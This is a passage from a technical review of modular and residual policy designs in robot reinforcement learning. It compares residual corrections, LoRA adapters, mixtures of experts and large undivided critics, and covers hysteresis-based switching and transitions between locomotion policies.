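Minimizing this error is the same problem as training a new policy, $a_{\text{base}} + \pi_{\text{res}}$, to copy the operator. Suppose the operator chooses 0.86 in a scene where the random base outputs 0.80 one time and 0.50 another. The network can fit both cases by outputting $0.86 - a_{\text{base}}$, which cancels the base. A small network then has to learn the whole task from a few takeovers.

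Guo and colleagues therefore give the network only the length of the base policy's planned step, not the base action itself. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the base policy succeeded 57.5% of the time and the corrected policy 95.0%. When they gave the network the base action, success fell to 40.0%, lower than with no correction.

This is strong evidence for the design, but the theorem does not fully explain why it works. If the camera images and robot state determine the base action, a sufficiently powerful network could infer that action and cancel it, even without receiving it as an input. Withholding the base action makes this shortcut harder for a small network to learn, and a penalty on large corrections discourages it further. The theorem also doesn't apply to ResiP, which learns from reward and has no target that contains the base action.

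A physical arm had to insert three kinds of plug. Two hours of human takeovers raised its success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%, measured over 30 trials, while retraining the base policy with the same amount of human effort raised it to 20.0%. The network learned after each takeover while the operator kept working, so the operator could watch it improve.

Guo and colleagues also worked with OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, which they could not fine-tune and which outputs occasional target positions instead of a stream of actions. They applied the correction to the model's input by describing each takeover in its next prompt. Success at putting a mug in a simulated microwave rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. This approach does not work for fine movements that need constant adjustment.

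### Routing among several corrections

A single residual policy may have to make very different corrections in different situations, and these can interfere with each other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this in *MoRE* by combining a base policy with soft routing. They first trained a humanoid robot to cross stairs, gaps and high platforms using a depth camera. They then added a set of experts to teach it four humanlike gaits: walking, running, crouching and lifting its knees high. For each gait, a separate network learned to distinguish the robot's motion from recorded human motion, and the robot earned reward for moving like a human.

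The experts are modules, and their combined output goes into the base network just before the action:

$$a_t = h\Big(z^{\text{base}}_t + \sum_i w_i\, z_{i,t}\Big).$$

Here $z^{\text{base}}_t$ is the output of the base's last hidden layer, $z_{i,t}$ is the output of expert $i$, $w_i$ is its weight from the router, and $h$ is the final part of the network, which produces the action. Wang and colleagues argue that a poor correction does less damage here than if it were added directly to the action, because $h$ has already learned to produce reasonable movements. This is plausible early in training, but the design doesn't limit how much damage a correction can do. If $h$ is a single linear layer with weights $W$, the experts add $W \sum_i w_i z_{i,t}$ to the base action, and this term can be of any size.

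The hybrid keeps some advantages of both designs. The robot starts with a policy that can already cross difficult ground, and different gaits can rely on different experts. But Wang and colleagues continue to train the base together with the experts, so they lose the protection from forgetting that a frozen base provides. Removing the experts afterwards may not restore the original policy.

Freezing the base and limiting each expert's correction would restore that protection, but routing would not let the agent move further from the base action. If every correction is between −0.10 and 0.10 and the weights sum to 1, the weighted average is also between −0.10 and 0.10. If the base action is 0.80, the agent can't reach 0.30 however many experts it has. Routing can help the agent choose a better correction, but the base policy's plan still has to be roughly right.

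There is little direct evidence that routing improves corrections. Sagar and Senanayake tried different networks for their motor adapter. A mixture of experts raised success by 4.5 percentage points and a plain network by 1.2, but this difference is well within the variation between runs. The Transformer they chose raised success by 18.3 points, though a plain network with a different configuration did even better in another comparison.

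### Correcting weights instead of actions

A designer can also keep the base policy's weights fixed and learn a small addition to them. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$. The *rank* $r$ is small, so the adapter has far fewer parameters than the original matrix. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 4 has 8,000 parameters instead of a million. Training usually starts with $B = 0$, so the network initially behaves like the base, just as it does with a zero-initialized residual policy.

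For an input $x$, the layer now outputs $Wx + BAx$, so the adapter adds a correction inside the network. Later layers transform that correction, so a small change in weights can produce a large change in the action. This means an adapter can switch the base to a different plan, but its effect on the action is not guaranteed to stay small. An adapter also requires access to the network's weights and a way to compute gradients through them. A residual policy needs neither, so it can correct a hand-written controller or a model that is available only through an interface.

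In theory, small adapters may be enough for reinforcement learning because rewards can carry little information. If the only reward is success or failure, each episode's reward carries at most one bit. The rewards from 10,000 episodes therefore supply at most 10,000 bits, while the rank-4 adapter stores 128,000 bits at 16 bits per parameter. This comparison is rough because the agent also learns from the states it visits, and training may not find a solution even if the adapter is large enough to store one.

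Yuan and colleagues compared Policy Decorator with fine-tuning methods that used LoRA, most of which did poorly. When applied to Behavior Transformer, two of these methods improved a few of the simulated-hand tasks but failed completely on the other group, which included stacking cubes and pushing a chair. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the randomly initialized critic gave useless gradients, which quickly pushed the policy away from behavior that worked. Fine-tuning also became effective when they shortened the tasks, which suggests that the difficulty lay in learning from rare rewards. Both explanations seem more likely than a lack of adapter capacity.

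## One larger undivided network

Selectors, routers and corrections usually add parameters to a policy, so when a modular network outperforms an undivided one, the gain may come from its size. It may also come from other changes made along with the modules, such as a better-balanced loss or a different way of feeding images into the network. If so, an undivided network with the same size and changes would do as well and be simpler to build.

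### Matching the number of parameters

In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) point out that papers on modular architectures often lack a simple baseline of similar size. They re-implemented soft modularization, PaCo and MOORE, and built a plain network for each, with three hidden layers in the policy and three in the critic. They widened these layers until the plain network had as many parameters as the modular one, or slightly fewer. Like the baseline from 2020, it was a multi-head network.

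All the designs used soft actor-critic and trained for 2 million steps per task (20 million on MT10 and 100 million on MT50). McLean and colleagues ran each design with ten random seeds and compared the averages of the middle half of the results, to limit the effect of very good or very bad runs. They also gave every design the same batch size and amount of stored experience per task. They left out soft modularization's task weights and PaCo's two safeguards because these change the training, not the architecture.

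The plain network equalled or beat the modular one at every matched size on both benchmarks. Widening it further helped, with diminishing returns, but adding a fourth layer made no difference.

The re-implementations came close to the published scores in most cases, which makes it less likely that weak re-implementations produced this result. On MT10, soft modularization with the old rewards came within half a point of its published score, and PaCo without its safeguards scored two points above its own. MOORE fell 5.5 points short of its published score on MT10 but came within a point on MT50.

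Leaving out PaCo's safeguards is more debatable, because restarting a failing task depends on the separate weights PaCo keeps for each task. The experiment shows that a plain network can match PaCo's architecture, but the comparison may have removed a practical advantage of the full method.

### A large critic and a small policy

The extra parameters helped mainly in the critic. McLean and colleagues started with 1,024 units per layer in both the policy and the critic on MT10, then shrank one network at a time to 400 or 200 units per layer. Shrinking the critic lowered success substantially, but shrinking the policy made little difference, even though a 200-unit layer has about 26 times fewer connections to the next layer than a 1,024-unit one. Their explanation is that the critic has to estimate the values of many actions across very different tasks, while the policy only has to produce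 one good action at a time.

The critic is needed only during training, so a robot can be trained with a large critic and run a small policy afterwards.

McLean and colleagues also measured the share of *dormant* neurons, which output almost nothing whatever the input. A network with many of them may have lost some of its ability to learn. On MT10, this share rose with network width, up to the largest size of 4,096 units per layer. On MT50, there were almost no dormant neurons at any size, and a set of 25 tasks fitted the same pattern. McLean and colleagues suggest that varied tasks keep more of the network in use. But success on MT10 also rose with width, so the dormant share is a poor guide to performance on the training tasks.

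In their *Meta-World+* tests, McLean and colleagues found that a multi-head network's success rate fell as the benchmark grew from 10 to 25 to 50 tasks, and they suspect that the network ran out of capacity. If so, a modular network with more parameters will tend to have a larger advantage over the multi-head network on MT50 than on MT10, regardless of what its modules do.

### Why the 2020 result was different

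An earlier result by Yang and colleagues seems to contradict all this, but the two studies differ in several ways. Their multi-head network scored 50.3% on MT50, compared with 60.0% for soft modularization, despite having 4.2 times the parameters.

| | Yang and colleagues | McLean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Old version, with very different scales | New version, at most 10 per step |
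| Goals | Fixed | Varied |
| Task weights in the loss | Modular network only | Neither network |
| Training steps on MT50 | 50 million modular, 100 million plain | 100 million for both |
| Plain network | 3 to 6 layers of 400 or 600 units | 3 layers, up to 4,096 units |
| Random seeds | 3 | 10 |

The plain network performed worse in 2020 despite training for twice as many steps, so too little training cannot be the reason. The task weights probably aren't the reason either, because Yang and colleagues tried them with the plain network on MT10 and saw little effect.

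The shape of the network is a better candidate. With 400 units per layer, success fell from 46.7% with four layers to 45.0% with six. Widening the layers from 400 to 600 units, however, raised success by 4 points with four layers and by 5 points with five. The 2020 comparison tested no layers wider than 600 units, so it stopped while extra width was still helping.

The rewards may matter even more. A critic usually learns by reducing its squared error. If its estimate of a value of 1,000 is off by 10%, the squared error is 10,000, while a 10% error on a value of 10 adds only 1, so tasks with large rewards dominate the updates to any weights shared by all tasks. The new rewards have similar scales across tasks, and in the *Meta-World+* tests they greatly reduced the critic's error. On MT50 they raised soft modularization from 60.6% to 65.8%, MOORE from 61.2% to 65.3% and PaCo from 18.6% to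 58.4%.

With the old rewards, the two best methods were soft modularization and PCGrad, which removes the conflicting parts of different tasks' gradients and does not divide the network. On MT50, their lead over the other methods shrank under the new rewards. Soft modularization may therefore have been compensating for badly scaled rewards, in which case both studies' conclusions would hold under their own conditions. Confirming this would require training the widened plain network on the old rewards.

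### Scaling the critic to a billion parameters

Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) scaled the large shared critic much further in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, training critics with up to a billion parameters. Their agent, BRC, has neither modules nor separate output layers. Its networks receive the state and a learned list of 32 numbers that identifies the task. The team tested BRC on 283 tasks, including controlling robot hands and humanoids and playing Atari games.

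On nine simulated humanoid tasks, enlarging an ordinary critic made performance worse. Enlarging it helped only when the network also had skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. The plain network on Meta-World worked without either, possibly because Meta-World's tasks are easier.

BRC also changes how the critic learns. It first divides each task's rewards by roughly the largest return seen so far on that task. The critic then assigns a probability $p_i$ to each of 101 possible returns between −10 and 10, and training reduces the *cross-entropy*

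$$L = -\sum_i y_i \log p_i,$$

where $y_i$ are the target probabilities. If a softmax turns scores $z_i$ into the probabilities, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i,$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. A task with huge rewards can no longer drown out the others as it can with squared error.

To find out which change mattered most, Nauman and colleagues tested every combination of the larger critic, the new loss and the learned task inputs. Widening the critic's layers from 512 to 4,096 units accounted for about 62% of the total improvement, although the policy's layers had only 256 units. Critics trained on one task stopped improving with size at around 64 million parameters, while the shared critic was still improving beyond 250 million.

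In these experiments, the gradients of different tasks conflicted less often as the critic grew, so a larger critic can reduce some of the interference that modules are meant to prevent. The learned task inputs also outperformed separate output layers at every size tested, so even the small division in a multi-head network was a disadvantage here.

BRC beat PaCo and PCGrad on Meta-World, but Nauman and colleagues took the PaCo and PCGrad scores from an earlier paper. The comparison shows that a very large undivided critic can beat a smaller modular design, but not what modules would add to a critic of the same size.

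On Atari, one BRC agent trained on 26 games, with 100,000 interactions in each, averaged 0.849 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Separate BRC agents averaged 0.667. But Boxing alone accounts for about four fifths of that difference, and the shared agent did worse than the separate ones on more than half of the games. Nauman and colleagues found that training on several tasks together usually helped when the tasks involved the same robot body, but sometimes brought no benefit when the bodies differed.

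### The Soft MoE layer

The same argument about size and structure arose over agents that learn one Atari game at a time, where larger networks often do worse. Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues proposed experts as a remedy in *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (2024). They mainly used DQN and Rainbow, two agents that estimate the Q-value of every joystick action and pick the action with the highest value, so the network that estimates values also determines the policy.

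An image encoder turns the screen into a coarse grid, with $d$ features at each position. An ordinary agent flattens the grid into one list and passes it to a large layer. Obando-Ceron and colleagues replaced that layer with a *Soft MoE* (soft mixture of experts), a design from computer vision. The Soft MoE keeps the features at each position together as one *token*. Its experts are modules, since a further layer has to turn their output into Q-values.

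Suppose there are $m$ tokens, stored as the rows of a matrix $X$, and $n$ experts. Each expert has $p$ *slots*, which are places for its inputs. A learned matrix $\Phi$ gives every token $i$ a score $(X\Phi)_{ij}$ for every slot $j$. The *dispatch weights* $D$ decide how much of each token goes into each slot:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{e^{(X\Phi)_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'=1}^{m} e^{(X\Phi)_{i'j}}}, \qquad \tilde X = D^\top X.$$

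For each slot, the weights on all the tokens sum to 1, so each row of $\tilde X$ is an average of tokens. Every expert processes its own slots, which gives the outputs $\tilde Y$. The *combine weights* $C$ then turn these back into one output per token:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{e^{(X\Phi)_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'=1}^{np} e^{(X\Phi)_{ij'}}}, \qquad Y = C\,\tilde Y.$$

This time the weights for each token sum to 1 across the slots. Soft modularization mixes only its modules' outputs, while Soft MoE also mixes its experts' inputs.

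Take two tokens, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and two experts with one slot each. If each token scores 1.1 for its own expert and 0 for the other, the softmax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The first expert receives $(0.75, 0.25)$ and the second receives $(0.25, 0.75)$. If the first doubles its input and the second triples it, they output $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.75, 2.25)$. The new version of the first token is

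$$0.75 \times (1.5,\ 0.5) + 0.25 \times (0.75,\ 2.25) \approx (1.31,\ 0.94).$$

Every expert has contributed to it, and gradients can flow through every step.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested the layer on 20 games, with five runs per game and 200 million steps per run. Going from one expert to eight raised Rainbow's score by about 20%. Making the ordinary layer eight times as wide, which adds a similar number of parameters, lowered it by about 40%. Hard routing, with one expert per token, also helped Rainbow, but adding more experts did not raise the score further. Extra losses that balanced the load between experts did not fix this.

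These results contradict the simplest version of the sceptical view, since adding parameters to the undivided network made performance worse. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also shrank each of the eight experts to an eighth of its size, so that together they were about as large as the original layer, and Rainbow kept its advantage. They concluded that much of the benefit comes from the structure that experts impose on the network. However, Rainbow also improved with a single expert, which fits that conclusion poorly.

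### One expert and separate tokens

Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) followed up on that result in *Don't Flatten, Tokenize! Unlocking the Key to SoftMoE's Efficacy in Deep RL* by testing the parts of the layer separately. Making one expert four times as wide gave Rainbow about the same score as using four experts. This held on the original 20 games, on a larger set of 60, and with an older type of image encoder.

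They also gave every expert enough slots to process all the tokens, which removed any pressure to specialize. The scores hardly changed, so the experts seem to be largely redundant. With one wide expert, using a single slot worked nearly as well as using the usual number.

The remaining difference was the format of the input. In a simplified Rainbow with no experts, Sokar and colleagues kept the image features as separate tokens, passed each token through the same layer, and summed or averaged the results. This change alone could improve scores significantly. Scrambling the features before dividing them into tokens gave the worst results of any format, which suggests that the features at one position need to stay together.

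If the encoder produces a 10 by 10 grid with 32 features at each position, flattening the grid gives a list of 3,200 numbers, and connecting that list to 512 units takes about 1.6 million weights. Using the same weights at every position takes only 32 × 512, or about 16,000. Shared weights also let an agent that learns what an enemy looks like in one part of the screen recognize it in the others. With the flattened list, the agent has to learn this separately for each part.

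*Impoola* (2025) also supports this explanation. It attributes unstable training to the long flattened list and instead averages each feature over the whole grid. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this averaging matches or exceeds the gains from mixtures of experts. Averaging discards the grid positions that Sokar and colleagues think are important, so the benefit may come mostly from fewer connections between the encoder and the next layer.

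This explanation has limits. A single wide expert did not significantly improve DQN, although four experts had not helped it much either. The explanation also applies mainly to agents that take images as input. Meta-World agents usually receive a list of 39 numbers with no grid to flatten, so the input format cannot explain the modular results there.

### Tasks that may still need modules

McLean and colleagues acknowledge that Meta-World is a favorable setting for a plain network. Its tasks are short and resemble one another more than Atari games do. A reward at every step guides the agent toward the goal. The agent also receives the exact positions of objects, so it doesn't have to find them in an image where something may block the view. Modules might matter more when tasks have less in common.

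Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mixture-of-World Models* that this is the case for *world models*, which predict what will happen next so that an agent can practice on imagined experience. During a warm-up phase, their system, MoW, groups tasks that have similar gradients, and each group has its own image encoder. A router then uses the task's identity to choose a few expert Transformers, which predict how the situation will change. Their outputs go into another Transformer that all the tasks share. Because the router's choice depends only on the task, each expert receives whole sequences of events rather than scattered moments.

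One MoW agent trained on the same 26 Atari games, with 100,000 interactions in each, averaged 110.4% of human performance. Separate copies of STORM, an undivided world model, averaged 114.2% but took about twice the total storage. BRC's shared agent reached 84.9%, but unlike MoW it does not learn from imagined experience, so MoW's higher score is weak evidence that modules help.

The comparison with a shared version of STORM is more useful. Zhang and colleagues gave STORM task information and trained it on all the games, but it failed to learn effectively. With several image encoders added, it still performed worse than MoW and was much worse at predicting what would happen next. This suggests that the expert Transformers contributed something that better image processing could not. But the size argument still applies. A stricter test would use an undivided Transformer as large as all of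 MoW's experts together, with the kind of normalization that let BRC's critic grow.

On MT50, MoW learned from images and reached 74.5% after 15 million training steps, while MOORE, which was given exact object positions, has a published score of 72.9% after 100 million. But MoW had 500 steps to finish each attempt and MOORE had 150. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) shows that Meta-World's hand-written controllers succeeded more than 90% of the time on only 42 of the 50 tasks with 150 steps per attempt, but on all 50 with 200. On the task of taking an object apart, their success rose from 50% to 91%. MoW's small lead over MOORE could easily come from its longer attempts.

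MoW also needs fewer steps. That advantage is harder to dismiss, but training on imagined experience probably explains much of it. MoW is also only partly modular, because each group of tasks has its own critic but one undivided policy chooses the actions for every task.

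## Handing over control and blending actions

In an agent divided into several policies, two policies may output different actions in the same state, which can't happen in an undivided network. The agent can follow one of them or blend the two actions into one that neither policy output. Which works better depends largely on how good the actions between the two are.

### Passing an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle drives at a steady speed toward an obstacle ten steps ahead, which extends 0.5 meters to either side of the vehicle's path. Steering at −1 moves the vehicle 0.1 meters left per step, and steering at +1 moves it 0.1 meters right. One policy always steers at −1 and the other always at +1. Either would clear the obstacle, since ten steps move the vehicle 1 meter sideways.

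If the agent gives the two policies equal weight and averages their actions, it gets

$$0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times (+1) = 0,$$

and the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle.

Averaging the action probabilities isn't much better, because the vehicle then steers at −1 or +1 at random at every step. It crashes unless at least eight of the ten choices it makes before reaching the obstacle go the same way. The chance of this is 112 in 1,024, or about 11%.

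If the vehicle chooses once at random and keeps that choice for all ten steps, it always gets past. A shorter *minimum holding time* may not be enough. If the vehicle chooses again after six steps, it turns back half the time and arrives only 0.2 meters from the center.

A selector could use the vehicle's position instead of chance, steering left from the left of the center line and right from the right. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) trained a DQN agent on a similar problem, and the agent learned a rule of this kind. The researchers then added errors of up to 0.1 to the measured position. Vehicles that started 0.15 to either side of the center line got past, but one that started on the line crashed because the measurements kept placing it on the wrong side. De Priester and colleagues point out that arbitrarily small errors can cause such a crash.

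Their remedy is *hysteresis*, which makes the threshold for switching depend on the current choice. In the example, a vehicle steering left might switch to steering right only when its measured position is more than 0.2 meters right of center. A measurement error of 0.1 meters at the center line is then too small to cause a switch, and the vehicle moves further from the threshold as it steers left. De Priester and colleagues trained two new policies on overlapping regions, so that both could act near the center, and used hysteresis to switch between them. This made the system robust to small measurement errors in both of their test problems.

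Making the policy smoother doesn't remove the difficulty. If a policy has no memory and its action changes smoothly with position, the vehicle's path also changes smoothly with its starting point. If some starting points lead past the obstacle on the left and others on the right, a starting point between them must lead into it. *Lyapunov based dynamic controller designs for reach-and-avoid problems* (2024) therefore adds a discrete choice with hysteresis to its controller, so that the system cannot stall in front of an obstacle. A soft router could also learn to go left from everywhere, but the route would be longer from some starting points.

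Correctly identifying the agent's situation doesn't prevent it from switching back and forth between policies either. *SAC-MoE* (2025) describes a simulated vehicle that responds differently to its controls in two modes. Each mode had its own policy, and the selector always had access to the true mode. The vehicle still got trapped at the boundaries between modes, oscillating between the two policies, and earned less reward than one of the policies did alone.

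Hysteresis can help even when the learned policy stays the same. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) compared one trained controller with and without hysteresis and found that the robot reversed its heading more often without it.

### Combining arms and legs

Blending makes more sense when the policies are useful for different parts of the same action. Suppose a humanoid has to walk while carrying a box, and one policy is good at moving the legs and the other at moving the arms. A selector would have to give up one of these skills at every step.

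Peng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *MCP*, combine such skills by multiplying probabilities. Their method, multiplicative compositional policies, defines the combined policy as

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)} \prod_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(a \mid s)^{w_i(s)},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the action distribution of expert $i$, $w_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1 from the router, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights don't have to sum to 1. An action is likely only if none of the heavily weighted experts considers it very unlikely.

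Each expert gives every joint $j$ a normal distribution with mean $\mu_{ij}$ and variance $v_{ij}$. Multiplying normal distributions adds their exponents, so the result is another normal distribution, with mean

$$\mu_j = \frac{\sum_i (w_i / v_{ij})\,\mu_{ij}}{\sum_i w_i / v_{ij}}.$$

A small variance means that the expert is precise about that joint, and dividing by it gives the expert more influence there. Suppose both experts have a weight of 1:

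| | Leg joint: mean (variance) | Arm joint: mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Leg expert | 0.80 (0.01) | 0 (0.09) |
| Arm expert | 0 (0.09) | 0.50 (0.01) |
| Product | 0.72 (0.009) | 0.45 (0.009) |

For the leg joint, the mean is $80 / (100 + 11.1) = 0.72$, close to the leg expert's 0.80. For the arm joint, the mean is close to the arm expert's 0.50. A plain average would give 0.40 and 0.25, too far from these experts' values. An additive mixture, $\sum_i w_i \pi_i$, draws one expert at each step and takes its whole action, so the robot moves either its leg or its arm well.

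Multiplication alone doesn't solve the obstacle problem. If the two steering policies have equal variances and weights, their product is centered on 0, so the vehicle crashes. The router can choose one policy by giving it a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0, but it still has to learn when to do this and to stick with its choice.

Peng and colleagues trained eight experts together by having simulated characters imitate clips of walking and turning. Each expert output a full action, but none had to control the body alone. Only the router received the goal, which kept a single expert from taking over every task. They then froze the experts and trained a new router for each new task. The table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three training runs.

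| Method | Heading, biped | Heading, T-Rex | Carrying, biped | Dribbling, biped | Dribbling, T-Rex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided network, from scratch | 0.927 | 0.840 | 0.027 | 0.072 | 0.065 |
| Undivided network, pretrained | 0.970 | 0.953 | 0.324 | 0.651 | 0.074 |
| Selector over seven trained policies | 0.834 | – | 0.001 | 0.546 | – |
| Option-critic | 0.952 | 0.830 | 0.346 | 0.046 | 0.098 |
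| Additive mixture | 0.918 | 0.672 | 0.013 | 0.073 | 0.070 |
| Network with a learned skill code | 0.970 | 0.686 | 0.456 | 0.768 | 0.115 |
| Multiplicative policies | 0.976 | 0.932 | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.781 |

In the heading task, the character only has to walk in a given direction. Most methods performed similarly with the biped, but not with the T-Rex, which has 55 degrees of freedom compared with the biped's 23. Dribbling a soccer ball to a target requires the character to balance, steer and control the ball at once, and only the multiplicative policies succeeded at this with the T-Rex.

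Peng and colleagues argue that methods limited to one expert at a time can't produce enough variety of movement. That can't be the whole explanation, because the network with a skill code can also vary its behavior continuously, and it scored only 0.115 on the T-Rex task. They suspect that network overfit the movements it had practiced. The T-Rex had 11 seconds of motion to imitate, while the biped and the humanoid had 230.

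The biped's dribbling scores also suggest that keeping the same choice for longer helps. The selector kept each policy for about a second and scored 0.546, while the additive mixture chose again 30 times a second and scored 0.073. But the two methods also trained their policies differently, and both failed at carrying a box.

Freezing the experts can also limit performance. Peng and colleagues trained a four-legged "ant" to run in three quarters of all possible directions, then tested it on the remaining quarter. A new router over the frozen experts reached 0.812, while an undivided network trained from scratch reached 0.951.

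### Why a handover can fail

An agent that chooses one complete policy at a time eventually has to switch between policies, and the switch can fail even when each policy works well on its own.

*Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) describes entries to a 2017 competition to make a simulated human skeleton run. One team trained a cautious policy to jump over the three obstacles at the start of the course, and a policy about 20% faster for the open ground after them. When the team switched directly from the first to the second, the runner fell because it was in a state the second policy had never encountered.

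A policy's *region of attraction* is the set of states from which the policy can bring the robot back to the policy's normal behavior. A handover is safe only if the robot's state is in the incoming policy's region. A walking robot may never enter the region of a policy that jumps with both feet together.

Switching policies can itself cause problems. Many policies take their own recent actions and observations as inputs, but a policy that has just taken over receives the previous policy's actions instead. The joint targets may also jump. If a knee is at 0.2 and the new policy immediately sets its target to 0.8, the motor may jerk the robot off balance.

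*Humanoid Hanoi* (2026) examined 400 trials in which a humanoid rearranged boxes. Failed attempts to put a box down tended to follow larger vertical and tilting movements just after the placing policy took over. This correlation doesn't show that the movements caused the failures, since a robot that is already unstable may both move more and fail more often.

Switching between policies can still work better overall than training a new one. In *Learning, locomotion, and navigation of soft synthetic snakes in three-dimensional, heterogeneous environments* (2026), a simulated snake reached 86.2% of its targets by switching between learned policies, compared with 81.1% using a policy trained from scratch on the mixed ground. When switching, the snake struggled with targets just outside a patch of different ground, where it needed a smooth change of gait that neither policy had learned.

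### Estimating whether the next policy can take over

One remedy is to delay the switch until the robot reaches a suitable state. In *Learning When to Switch*, Tidd, Cosgun and colleagues (2020) trained separate policies for a simulated two-legged robot to walk, cross gaps, climb stairs and get over steps. They then switched policies at random distances before each obstacle and recorded whether the robot got across and took two more steps without falling. With 100,000 data points per terrain, they trained a network for each policy to estimate the chance of a successful handover from the robot's current state. The robot switched when the estimate reached 0.85, or just before the obstacle if it never did.

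They tested several rules on 2,500 courses, each with seven obstacles in random order. The robot always knew which type of obstacle came next.

| Method | Courses completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Switch at a random distance | 10.1 |
| Switch as soon as the obstacle is detected | 60.1 |
| Switch at the best fixed distance for each pair of policies | 59.0 |
| Switch when the robot's weight is over its feet | 66.8 |
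| Switch when the learned estimate is high | 71.4 |
| Same, with policies trained from random poses | 0.7 |
| Selector trained on mixed courses | 72.4 |
| Undivided network trained on mixed courses | 90.2 |

How the policies were trained mattered much more than the estimator. In the main tests, every policy had learned to start from the same standing pose and pause briefly, so their regions of attraction overlapped somewhat. Policies trained from random poses without the pause were individually better at crossing gaps (75.5% against 56.3%) and climbing stairs (59.0% against 52.1%), but they barely worked when combined.

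The undivided network completed the most courses, but it had the advantage of training on mixed courses, while the estimators trained on only one type of obstacle at a time. Tidd and colleagues argue that a real robot may not be able to practice on every combination. They estimate that adding a new terrain to two existing ones would take about 20 hours with their method and 34 hours with the undivided network.

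One drawback of the method is that every estimator needs retraining when a new policy joins the set, because the robot may then arrive in new kinds of states. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) offers some evidence that estimators can work with policies they weren't trained on. It trained a policy to bring a humanoid to a safe stop, and estimators of whether that policy could still take over. The estimators were trained on states from a walking policy, but also worked when a policy that copies human motion was in control.

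### Preparing the robot for the next policy

Waiting doesn't help if the robot never enters the next policy's region of attraction. *Learning Setup Policies* (Tidd, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) adds a *setup policy* between the walking policy and the next one. It starts as a copy of the walking policy, then learns to bring the robot into that region and to decide when to hand over.

Its reward uses the value function $V$ of the next policy, which estimates the return that policy would get from each state. Such estimates can be far too high in states the policy has never visited, so the reward reduces their influence where they look unreliable:

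$$\hat r_t = \big(1 - \min(0.15\,\delta_t^2,\, 1)\big) \times 0.01\,V(s_t), \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward the next policy would receive, and $\delta_t$ measures how badly that policy's value function $V$ predicted what happened over one step. If $V$ is 100, the setup policy receives 0.85 when $\delta_t$ is 1 and nothing when $\delta_t$ is 3. The setup policy also gets credit for rewards after the handover, so it learns whether it left the robot in a good state. Without that credit, success on a difficult jump fell from 82.2% to 12.3%.

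The robot had to jump over a block 50 centimeters high. Switching directly from walking to jumping worked in 1.5% of trials, and the 2020 estimator never succeeded because there were almost no suitable states for it to find. An earlier way of training transition policies, which rewards the robot for getting closer to states where the handover has worked before, succeeded in 51.3%. An undivided network, which can do best on other obstacles, never succeeded here, even when training started with easier versions of the task.

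On courses with five types of obstacle, setup policies raised the success rate from 1.9% with direct switching to 71.2%. Most of that gain came from the jump. When the jump was removed, the success rate was 68.2% with direct switching and 76.7% with setup policies. For the easier obstacles, switching early sometimes worked better because it gave the robot more time to straighten its path.

*REACH* (2026) also uses learned transition policies, which take a humanoid into a crawl and back up. When their training included less random variation, they succeeded in only 15 of 25 trials in one direction and 17 of 25 in the other. A transition policy can therefore also fail when it takes over if the preceding policy leaves the robot in an unfamiliar state.

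A designer who can retrain the main policies may not need an extra one. *PingpongDuo* (2026) trains a table tennis robot's footwork starting from the positions and speeds at the end of its strokes, and its strokes starting from the states that its footwork produces. *LHM-Humanoid* (2025) does something similar for a simulated character that carries several objects in turn. The second policy starts training from the state in which the first one finishes, where the character may be crouching or facing the wrong way. This exposes each policy to realistic handovers, but it gives up some of the independence that makes separate policies attractive, because changing one policy may mean retraining the next.

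### Blending during the handover

The runner in the 2017 competition stopped falling when the team changed policies gradually. Over $n = 150$ steps, its action was

$$a = \Big(1 - \frac{k}{n}\Big)a_{\text{jumper}} + \frac{k}{n}\,a_{\text{sprinter}},$$

where $k$ counts the steps since the change began. Halfway through, this is an equal average, which caused the crash in the obstacle example. It works here because both policies are trying to run forward, so an action between theirs is still a way of running.

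*Adaptive Tracking of a Single-Rigid-Body Character in Various Environments* (Kwon, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested how different two gaits could be for a simulated character to switch directly between their policies. Direct switches worked when the gaits' speeds were within 30% of each other, or when both policies were exceptionally robust. For larger differences, such as a walk at 1.8 meters per second and a run at 3.6, the researchers blended the two policies over one second. They timed direct switches for moments when the character's posture and foot contacts were compatible. Their physics model treats the whole body as a single rigid block, so a real robot may have less room for error.

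### BAT

*BAT* (Baek, Kim and Ha, 2026) combines several of these remedies on a humanoid robot. It uses two existing controllers, both complete policies, and keeps them frozen. The *decoupled* controller handles the upper and lower body separately, which makes it steady and precise with its arms. The *coupled* controller moves the whole body together and is better at running and other dynamic movements. The robot has to follow a long sequence of recorded human motions without falling.

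The selector chooses five times a second, while the controllers act 50 times a second, so each choice lasts at least ten control steps. It consists of two predictors:

- OpVQ-VAE looks only at the motion the robot is supposed to follow. It converts the last half second into four codes from a vocabulary of 256, then predicts the better controller from them. Because different motions share codes, it can generalize to new ones. Its training labels come from running both controllers from the same states in simulation.
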